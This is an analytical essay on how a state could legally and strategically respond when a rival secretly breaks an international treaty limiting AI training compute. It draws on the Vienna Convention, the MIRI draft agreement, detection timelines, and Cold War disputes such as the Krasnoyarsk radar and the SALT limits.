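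Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. If A needs to act urgently to preserve its rights, it can skip the announcement and the offer, but not the demand. It must suspend its countermeasures once B has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both, unless B fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith.

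A must still meet some obligations after B's breach. It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or search B's embassy, and it must follow any procedure the two have agreed for settling the dispute. B's breach also does not excuse A from its obligations to a third country. If the cluster were on C's territory, for example, A could not withhold what it owed C unless C had also broken an obligation.

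The response must also be proportionate. Arbitrators had to decide whether a response met this requirement in a dispute over air travel between France and the United States. In May 1978 the airline Pan Am began flying passengers from the American west coast to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. France claimed that its air agreement with the United States didn't allow the change, and French police kept passengers from leaving one of the planes in Paris. In response, the American authorities ordered Air France to stop its flights between Paris and Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration the day before the order was due to take effect.

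The arbitrators decided that Pan Am had been within its rights and that the American response was lawful. The order would have hurt French airlines somewhat more than France had hurt Pan Am. But the arbitrators also gave weight to the principle at stake, since the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. They admitted they could judge proportionality only approximately, and one of the three had serious doubts about their conclusion.

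Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube failed the same test. Hungary had broken the treaty first, but Czechoslovakia responded by taking 80 to 90 per cent of the water from a shared stretch of the river. The court held that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share.

A's safest countermeasure would probably be to withhold declarations of its own training runs, much as the United States withheld data from Russia under New START. The Commission considers a response more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach, or a closely related one.

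Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. This is difficult if A withholds declarations, because advance notice of an activity is useless once the activity has taken place. A could partly make up for this by keeping full records of its runs and promising to hand them over when B complies. If the agreement also limited the size of runs, a large run by A would be harder to defend, because even if A later deleted the resulting model, its engineers would keep what they had learned.

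The greatest danger for a state responding to a suspected breach is being wrong about the facts. The arbitrators in the Pan Am case remarked that each state decides for itself what its legal position is towards other states. The International Law Commission warns against reading too much into this remark, because France had in fact broken the agreement. A state that misjudges the situation is responsible for its actions, even if the mistake was honest.

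In the earlier example, a single alarm left A only about 49 per cent sure that B was cheating. If A stopped declaring its runs on that basis and B's building turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine, A would be the only state in breach. B could then lawfully take countermeasures against A.

### Responses that need no finding

A can avoid that risk by choosing a response that breaks no obligation. Lawyers call this retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that a state was already free to engage in. A could recall its ambassador, cancel aid that it had never promised to continue, refuse to sell chips to B or build more data centres of its own. It could do all of this on the day of the first alarm, because retorsion doesn't require a finding, a notice period or even a breach. The proportionality rule for countermeasures doesn't apply either.

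Other treaties may forbid an act that looks like retorsion. American limits on chip exports to China did not depend on a finding that China had broken an AI agreement, but China still complained about them to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the limits were a matter of national security. If A had promised B access to chips, in a trade treaty or in the compute agreement itself, refusing to sell them would be a countermeasure, and A would need a breach by B to justify it.

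### If many states have joined

In a treaty with many parties, A's response could harm members that have done nothing wrong. Article 60 therefore allows three ways to respond, each with its own condition.

| Who may act | What they may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All the parties except the one in breach | Suspend or end the treaty, either with that state alone or among all of them | Unanimous agreement |
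| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach | A special effect on that party |
| Any party except the one in breach | Suspend the treaty for itself, towards everyone | A treaty of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position |

Because collective action requires unanimity, a single state friendly to B could block it. A could invoke the right of a specially affected party if, for example, B had trained its model to attack A's networks. But most breaches of a compute agreement would have no single victim, and A might struggle to show that it had suffered more than the other parties.

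The rule on radical change fits much better. The lawyers who drafted Article 60 had disarmament treaties in mind, because a state can't safely keep to a limit that a rival is ignoring, and it can't rearm against that rival alone. The same is true of a ban on large training runs. If A trained a bigger model in response to B, it would have that model in its dealings with every other member too. The rule fits less well if a treaty only requires declarations, since C can often safely keep declaring its own runs even if B doesn't.

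If A suspended its limits on this ground, C and D would face two states training without limits, and they could invoke B's breach in the same way. The treaty could collapse without any state having decided to end it. Article 60 doesn't allow A to end a multilateral treaty on its own, but in this situation suspension might have much the same effect.

Every party would also count as injured under a treaty of this kind, so each could take countermeasures against B. Under other treaties, a state with only a general interest in compliance can demand that B stop. The Commission left open whether such a state may also take countermeasures, because it found state practice controversial and still at an early stage.

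A treaty may also have its own procedure for breaches, which Article 60 leaves intact. The MIRI draft lists measures that the Executive Council "may" take after finding a breach, so even a unanimous finding wouldn't oblige the Council to act. The draft also doesn't make the Council's procedure exclusive. If B vetoed a finding, A could probably still rely on Article 60, although B would argue that A had accepted the Council as the judge when it joined. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can prevent a party from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. Their draft would be clearer if it stated whether members may suspend their obligations after a veto.

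### Leaving without alleging a breach

Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party judges this for itself and needn't accuse anyone of a breach. In 2002, for example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice because it wanted to build missile defences, without claiming that Russia had broken the treaty. A similar clause in a compute agreement would help a state that was convinced another party was cheating but couldn't prove it without exposing a source.

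Without such a clause, a party may withdraw only if the other parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the Vienna Convention requires at least 12 months' notice.

Proposals for AI agreements differ on how long the notice period should be. Both versions of the MIRI draft require 12 months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up with the members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile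 of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke acknowledges that the figure would need to change if construction became faster or if members could monitor or prevent the outsider's growth.

That reasoning doesn't apply to B, whose chips are already in place. The table shows how much computing B's 10,000 H100-equivalents could do during various notice periods, under the same optimistic assumptions about efficiency.

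| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Computing by B's cluster in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | About 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | About 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| MIRI draft; Outer Space Treaty | 12 months | About 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even during the shortest of these notice periods, B could do nearly 80 times as much computing as the MIRI draft allows for a single training run, while A was still bound by the limit. Withdrawal is therefore a poor response to a breach that is already under way, unless A can also suspend its obligations or take countermeasures during the notice period.

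The MIRI draft has another disadvantage for an innocent party. During the 12 months, a departing state must either permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad, into the custody of bodies that the Council approves. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a state from leaving in order to build superintelligence, and they note that other parties could still act against it after it left. But the draft makes no exception for a state that leaves because another has cheated, so A would have to give up its chips while B kept its hidden ones. A would do better to suspend the agreement under Article 60, which has no such condition.

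A cheating state may also try to withdraw from the agreement. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but it suspended the announcement a day before the withdrawal took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had only one day of notice left to give. Finke points out that other states have never agreed that the withdrawal was legitimate. Even a valid withdrawal wouldn't cancel a state's responsibility for breaches it committed while it was a member.

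Finke also suggests that a treaty without an exit clause might allow withdrawal for a "fundamental change of circumstances" if an outsider came close to overtaking the members. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention permits this in principle, but only for a change that the parties did not foresee. The parties could hardly claim not to have foreseen a danger that researchers had described before anyone signed. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary in the Danube case.

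### If the accord isn't binding

If A and B had made only a political accord, B's undeclared run would not break the law of treaties. A could abandon its own commitments under the accord at once, without notice or proof. But it would have no right to take countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to an unlawful act. A could stop selling chips that it had never promised to sell, but it could not break a trade treaty with B in response.

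Governments sometimes disagree later about whether they made a binding promise. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. In 1974 it had held that France bound itself by publicly stating that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If A and B don't want legal obligations, they should write that into the accord.

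The existing AI commitments would give A very little to rely on. The Shenzhen understanding between Washington and Beijing has no published text, so outsiders can't tell whether the two governments meant it to be binding. The White House accord isn't a treaty, because the other parties to it are companies.

Breaking a political accord could damage B's reputation, just as breaking a binding agreement could. Finke expects that, unless states can switch off each other's chips, reputation would be the main reason for great powers to keep even a binding agreement. But under a political accord, A would have no legal claim to make B delete the model or put it under supervision.

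## When does a breach matter strategically?

Even if A can prove a breach and knows what the law allows, it still has to judge how much the breach matters. American officials had a standard for this during the Cold War, which the negotiator Paul Nitze explained to the National Press Club on 15 December 1987. A week earlier, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles, and critics worried that the Soviets would hide some.

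Nitze agreed that the Soviets could hide some missiles. Guaranteeing that they hadn't would require inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal, and the United States didn't want Soviet inspectors to have such powers on American soil. According to the text of his speech in the CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* (1988), he thought verification was effective if it could detect any "militarily significant" breach in time for the United States to respond. A few hidden missiles wouldn't be militarily significant. To turn them into a useful force, the Soviets would have had to test them, train troops and maintain bases, and the United States could detect all of that. Nitze also told senators that a secret force would become steadily less reliable, according to the press report *INF TREATY SAFEGUARDS UNPRECEDENTED*.

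His standard comes down to a comparison of times:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the breach pays off

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. Hafemeister (2005) quotes both versions in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

The comparison works for AI, but Nitze's reassurance about hidden weapons applies poorly to secret models. B's engineers could test a secret model in the building where they trained it, and it wouldn't deteriorate in storage. B would still need chips to run it, which gives A some chance to respond later.

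### Grave in law, harmless in practice, and the reverse

Suppose meteorologists in B train a weather model with 2 × 10²² FLOP, and B's government declares the run three weeks late. If the agreement has the MIRI draft's reporting rule, B has clearly breached it, and on a literal reading of Article 60 the breach might even be material. But the delay probably matters little to A strategically. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computing in 34 minutes, and Scher and colleagues write that models trained at around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous.

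Suppose that, two years after the agreement begins, B declares on time a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's limit. If algorithms have kept improving threefold each year, the resulting model will be about as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. A may have a serious problem even though B has stayed within the limit.

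Improvements can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals almost two years of ordinary progress. Daley points out that developers can also add abilities by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, so there may be no new training run to declare.

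In the second case, A would be wrong to accuse B of a breach and should ask for a lower limit instead. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft also restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to approved techniques, so B couldn't lawfully use a new algorithm in a run of that size. An agreement that only requires declarations, like the one between A and B, has neither safeguard.

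The same mismatch appeared in the Cold War. Hafemeister describes the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as a clear violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but not a militarily significant one, because it could have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

Governments don't always want to weigh breaches in this way. In 1992 the US Senate required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The resulting report, delivered in March 1993, devoted 11 pages to violations and little more than one to the comparison. It assessed the INF Treaty in a single sentence, which said that the treaty had, on balance, strengthened Western security. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, while most of the listed violations concerned matters such as how crews had moved or parked equipment. Hafemeister, who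 complained about the report, worked for the Senate committee that demanded the comparison and so had reason to be disappointed, but the page counts support his complaint.

### What B gains, and who can catch up

A should first ask what the breach lets B do that it couldn't do before. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP using familiar methods might therefore give B little that it couldn't already download. The same run with a much better algorithm could give B new capabilities, so A needs to know the method as well as the size of the run.

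How much the gain matters also depends on the gap between the rivals. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, using a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues had earlier suggested that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

By a rough calculation, China could close a gap like that with a secret training run of slightly less than twice the legal limit. This assumes that both countries train models at the same limit, that the whole American lead comes from better algorithms, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Seven months of progress is then worth a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. In reality some of the lead comes from having more chips, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a breach needn't be enormous to matter between close rivals.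 A country two years behind that did the same thing would still be about 17 months behind.

The more an agreement slows progress, the more valuable the same breach becomes. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, a training run at twice the compute limit would be worth about 20 months of progress instead of seven or eight.

These comparisons treat AI as a contest between states. Scher and colleagues are more worried about a superintelligence that nobody can control, and for them it hardly matters whether the country that builds it was ahead or behind. On their view, a breach by a country well behind the leaders could be as grave as one by a superpower if it came close enough to the dangerous level. Two governments that agree on the facts of a breach may therefore disagree about how serious it is, because one mainly fears a rival getting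 ahead and the other mainly fears losing control of AI.

A breach may also threaten some members more than others. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq. If B's secret model mainly helped it break into A's networks, distant members of a compute agreement might show similarly little interest.

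A breach by B matters less if A can catch up. Suppose B has completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents. If A has a similar cluster available, it could match the run in about 117 days. If A first had to build a data centre, the wait would roughly double, even if A matched the fastest construction of a frontier site so far, about four months. Iklé called responses like this "restorative measures", because they return the military situation to what it was before the agreement.

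Restoring the balance works only if B's lead doesn't grow in the meantime. Daley thinks states are most likely to accept monitoring when neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. But Scher and colleagues think that AI systems that can do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. If they are right, eight months might be too long to wait. Nobody can know this in advance, so A should give more weight to a secret run that seems designed to automate AI research than to another run of the same size.

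### What the breach says about B

A breach that gains B little can still be important evidence of B's intentions. Iklé argued that a violation should remove doubts about whether the violator was peaceful or cooperative. Baker's concern with patterns of small violations follows the same reasoning.

A may learn more from how B broke the agreement than from how much computing was involved. One late declaration suggests disorganisation. If B's engineers falsified logs, or divided one run among several sites to keep each part below the limit, they knew the rule and planned to evade it. Repeated late declarations are harder to interpret, especially if they all come from the same laboratory and always arrive after training has finished.

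Governments can read too much into such evidence. In 1990 the United States learned that three of the Soviet Union's allies had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The Soviets said they had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect. There were only 72, but the American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister finds the case confusing, because the United States had a comparable arrangement with West Germany over Pershing missiles. American negotiators hadn't asked about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss their own.

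### How much time A would have

Nitze's standard depends on time, and the MIRI draft contains enough figures to test it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but less precise, and achieve half their maximum speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times as large, so 10,000 H100s, which are 625 times as many chips, would take 7.3 × 100 ÷ 625 = 1.17 days, or about 28 hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 117 days.

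The table compares the current draft's deadlines for answering complaints and admitting inspectors with the progress of a secret training run on B's cluster, assuming A complains when the run begins.

| Time since training began | What happens | Computing done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | B must admit inspectors, if the Council ordered an inspection immediately | 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 28 hours | The run reaches the draft's limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
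| 36 hours | B must acknowledge the complaint | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 days | B must explain itself | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 days | B must admit inspectors, if the Council waited for the explanation and then acted immediately | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 117 days | The run reaches a hundred times the limit | 10²⁶ FLOP |

A could save time by requesting an inspection immediately, since the draft doesn't require it to wait for B's explanation. In the best case, inspectors would arrive four hours before the run reached the limit. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, which requires consensus. A also probably wouldn't know when training had begun.

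The assumed speed is optimistic. If B's chips achieved only 20 to 50 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, the range used earlier for estimating a run from outside, they would need between 56 hours and almost six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the slower speed, an early inspection would be much more useful, but the Council would still have no time to act if it waited for B's explanation.

So A can't count on stopping a run that only just exceeds the limit on a hidden cluster of this size. A has a better chance of stopping a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because even if A discovered it on day 60 and the whole procedure took six days, B would still have about 51 days of training left. However, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in about 12 days. A cluster of 1,000 would need 12 days to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough for inspectors to interrupt, but satellites may well miss a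 site that small.

A has more time if the agreement also forbids undeclared clusters, because that breach continues for as long as the cluster stays hidden. If B has to put up the building first, A may be able to object before any training starts. A also has time to respond when B keeps inspectors out, though A won't know what B is doing in the meantime.

Breaches at declared sites should be the easiest to stop. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The technical body can also order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. Neither step requires a complaint or a vote by the Council.

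These margins will shrink if algorithms keep improving. Suppose reaching some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which B's cluster could perform in 117 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cluster would need 13 days in two years and about 35 hours in four. In less than three years, the run would take less time than the six-day procedure. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden capacity. A would therefore have less time to find a smaller site.

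Scher and colleagues recognise that if countries keep their chips, breakout, a rush to build superintelligence before others can intervene, may be too fast to stop. If states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. Given the timings above, their optimism seems to depend heavily on finding secret clusters before training begins.

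### If A finds out too late

Daley argues that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after B has trained and copied the model. He wants both monitoring that reports on chips during training and a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity.

A trained model is a file, so it can easily be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, also called weights, takes up one terabyte if each is stored as one byte, and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could count Soviet missiles as they were destroyed, but if B deleted its model in front of inspectors, they would have no reliable way to know whether it had kept a copy.

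But B needs chips to use the model. If A's discovery led B to give up its 10,000 H100-equivalents, leaving it only an undeclared cluster of 16, its capacity to run the model would fall by a factor of 625. That would be a serious loss if B had planned to run thousands of copies to do AI research or replace workers. For uses like these, detection after training had finished could still meet Nitze's standard, because A would have time to deny B most of the benefit.

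Other uses need far less computing. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to sixteen H100s to go undeclared. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. B might need only a cluster of that size to look for a weakness in the software of A's power grid, or to get help designing a biological weapon. Taking away the large cluster would do little to prevent either.

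B could also hide the model in a declared data centre, among the AI services that the agreement allows. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check for new training much more easily than they could check that an existing model wasn't doing something dangerous. They warn that checking what existing models are doing might become impossible if AI becomes more capable. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

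Even if A detected a breach late, it would still learn which weaknesses in its own networks to repair first and whether it needed to start catching up. It would also have reason to watch for unusual demand for chips in B, since B would need more of them to use the model widely. How much this helps depends on what the model can do with only a few chips, which A may not know until B has used it.

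## How did Washington and Moscow respond to each other's breaches?

Governments before State A have caught a rival breaking an agreement and struggled to decide what to do. In four disputes over nuclear arms, the United States formally found that Moscow had failed to keep its commitments, and it responded differently each time. Minutes of White House meetings show what Ronald Reagan's advisers said in private about two of the disputes, both from the 1980s. The equivalent records for the two later disputes are still mostly secret, so historians must rely on the reasons officials gave in public.

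### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Such a defence would need large radars, which take longer to build than its other parts. The treaty therefore restricted the radars to give each side years of warning if the other began to cheat. Under Article VI(b), new radars for detecting a missile attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outward.

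In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviets had been building it for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to *National Security Decision Directive 313*, a set of negotiating instructions from 1988 published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

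Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans replied that its antenna was angled to watch the horizon, as a missile-warning radar must, and that other Soviet radars were better at tracking satellites. In January 1984, six months after the discovery, Reagan told Congress that the radar almost certainly broke the treaty. A year later his administration dropped the "almost certainly". Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the radar was an isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation.

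Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right. In an internal note that December, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). He also noted that the Soviet side had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

American officials disagreed about why the Soviets had built the radar inland. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, forwarded a letter from twenty senators who believed the radar was meant to direct a battle against incoming missiles. It was near Soviet missile bases, and its inland position reduced warning time by at least six minutes, which would be odd for a warning radar. But in July 1988, CIA director William Webster told Reagan that the radar probably filled a gap in Soviet warning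 coverage, and that the Soviets had built it inland because the land further out was "all wasteland" (*Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Foreign Relations of the United States).

Later evidence supports Webster. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker in September 1989 that the installation was a warning radar, built at that site for convenience and to save money. The radar broke the treaty under either explanation, but choosing a site for those reasons was much less alarming than preparing a nationwide defence.

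### The argument over "material breach"

At the July 1988 meeting, Reagan's advisers all agreed that the radar was a serious violation, but they debated whether to declare it a material breach, the legal category that can justify suspending or ending a treaty. Powell pointed out in his memorandum that the United States could already respond in any way the treaty allowed, and needed the declaration only if it wanted to go further. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty.

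Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted the declaration anyway. He argued that if Reagan wouldn't make it in so clear a case, no future president would. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at that summer's treaty review, thought the threat of a declaration would give him some leverage.

The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring the radar a material breach. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, described "material breach" as "magic words" that would signal an intention to withdraw. Paul Nitze expected the Soviets to use the procedures in the Vienna Convention to tie up the United States for years. The Soviets had also stopped building the radar in October 1987, and it was still three or four years from working.

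General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, argued that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. B could say the same about a hall of idle chips. But the treaty restricted radars because they took a long time to build, and a government that waited until one was working would lose most of the warning the rule was meant to provide. Powell reported that most of the advisers accepted this argument.

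Attorney General Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar who has committed a crime even if he climbs back out of the window. He first said that the question "isn't a political issue", later that it was political and not legal, and finally that it was "simply a matter of fact". His changing answers are understandable, because the advisers were using the same term both to describe the radar and to threaten the treaty.

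The advisers reached no decision that day. Three National Security Council staff members then recommended against a declaration for the time being (*Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*). They reasoned that nothing about the radar had changed recently, and that people would ask what the United States meant to do about the breach, which nobody could yet answer. They admitted that earlier attempts to agree on responses to Soviet violations had mostly failed.

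Reagan took their advice. On 8 August the White House said in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) that he would have to consider a declaration and "appropriate and proportionate responses" if the Soviets did not resolve the matter. He never made the declaration. Two days before leaving office in January 1989, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding, according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

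### How the radar came down

The United States did have one effective response, which was to refuse to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty, known as START. Soviet leaders had also begun to consider what they could get in return for the radar. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, suggested that as a last resort Moscow could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Their paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, is in the National Security Archive.

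A Soviet official made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, while still insisting the radar was legal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States refused the offer, which would have restricted Reagan's plans for missile defence. Moscow then proposed turning the site into an international space centre. By then the dispute had become a matter of "face", as one ambassador put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

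In September 1988, the American officials Nitze and Timbie wrote in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President* that the Soviets had to destroy both antennas and the two buildings that held them. The power supply and some other structures might stay, as long as nothing left on the site shortened the time needed to build a forbidden radar there. A could apply the same test to B's cluster by asking how quickly B could start training again with whatever remained.

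In September 1989 Gorbachev promised unconditionally to dismantle the radar. On 23 October Shevardnadze admitted publicly that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and by May 1990 dismantling had begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two countries signed START in July 1991. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002 for unrelated reasons.

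Moscow complained throughout about the modern warning radars that the United States was installing at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, since the treaty confined new ones to a country's own territory. American officials said they were only modernising older radars at the same sites. They refused to give up the two radars in return for Moscow giving up the one at Krasnoyarsk, and the United States kept both.

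The Soviets also objected to new American radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called that charge weak, since both radars were on the edge of the country, as the treaty required. The complaint about the radars in Greenland and England was harder to dismiss. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Shevardnadze said that dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar would give Moscow the legal and moral right to press that complaint. He also said it would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to START. American pressure worked partly because Gorbachev wanted both treaties, and a Soviet leader who cared less about them might have finished the Krasnoyarsk radar.

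### Reagan and the SALT limits

The dispute over the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) concerned weaker commitments. The SALT I limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and the Senate never approved the SALT II treaty of 1979. In 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut either agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The promise was political, so he could drop it at will.

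SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. An existing missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload changed by more than 5 per cent. In February 1983 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25, which American officials considered a second new type and Moscow described as an improved version of the older SS-13. In a January 1984 report, Reagan called the SS-25 a probable violation, and by June 1985 he called the violation "clear and irreversible". His administration also accused the Soviets of encrypting the data their missiles transmitted during tests, which made it harder to determine whether a missile counted as new.

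In June 1985 Reagan said he would "go the extra mile" by dismantling an old Poseidon submarine to stay within the limits. He also asked the Pentagon for "proportionate responses" to the Soviet violations. Eight options were ready by late March 1986. *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records the discussion.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted responses that were militarily significant, affordable, different from existing plans, and reversible if the Soviets complied. Few of the options met all four tests. One option was to keep two more Poseidon submarines that the navy was due to scrap, but Reagan thought this might be "shooting ourselves in the foot" because they were nearly worn out. Another was to copy the Soviets and encrypt American test data. CIA director William Casey objected that this would give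 up a moral advantage while the United States was trying to stop the practice. Officials also considered more research on chemical and biological weapons, but struggled to connect it with what the Soviets had done.

Reagan preferred to replace 50 single-warhead missiles with 50 three-warhead missiles from storage. This was cheap and fairly quick, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said it offered the best military return. It would have added 100 warheads to a force of about 7,000, an increase of 1.4 per cent. Baker, then Treasury secretary, thought most of the options were only symbolic.

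John Whitehead, the deputy head of the State Department, warned against breaking the numerical limits. He said the Soviets had respected them and that a US breach would give Moscow an excuse to ignore them too. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US arms control agency, replied that the Soviets were already over one limit, by roughly the number of missiles carried by two Poseidon submarines. He thought the worst course was to publicise violations and then do nothing.

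On 27 May, Reagan (1986) announced in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that he would scrap the two submarines as planned, but that future American forces would depend on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. The United States would exceed the SALT II limits towards the end of the year, when it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. This gave the Soviets about six months to change his mind. Reagan also promised that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union.

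In 1985, Moscow accused Reagan of "crawling" out of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. After the 131st bomber entered service on 28 November 1986, Moscow said it would keep to the treaty's limits for the time being.

The breakdown that Whitehead feared did not follow, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later. But Reagan's decision did not undo the violations, because the Soviets kept deploying the SS-25. Money also limited the American response. Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that, after the May decision, the White House had considered retiring two more Poseidons that were due for an overhaul.

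### Senator Wallop's complaint

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, argued in a 1983 article, "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?", that Americans were spending too much time on whether the Soviets had broken the rules. Reagan's national security adviser recommended the article to the president that October. The full text is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

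SALT II prohibited the "rapid reload" of missile launchers, and in 1980 American intelligence saw the Soviets practise reloading launchers in a few days. Senators argued about whether a few days was rapid. Wallop thought this argument missed the point, which was that the Soviets were preparing to keep firing after a first nuclear exchange. Under SALT I, the Soviets had also replaced most of their single-warhead SS-11 missiles with new types that carried several warheads. This stretched the agreement's definitions without directly breaking them, but it created the threat to American missiles that the negotiators had wanted to prevent.

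He blamed how the agreements were written. Negotiators had limited launchers because satellites could count them, but left out much of what made the missiles dangerous. A limit on chips is open to the same criticism because it leaves out algorithms.

Wallop also drew on Fred Iklé to explain why democracies respond slowly. Politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement don't want to admit that it has failed. Admitting it would also force them to propose a new policy, which would probably be expensive and frightening. They can always find a reason to wait for the next round of talks, and each ally can point to the others' hesitation.

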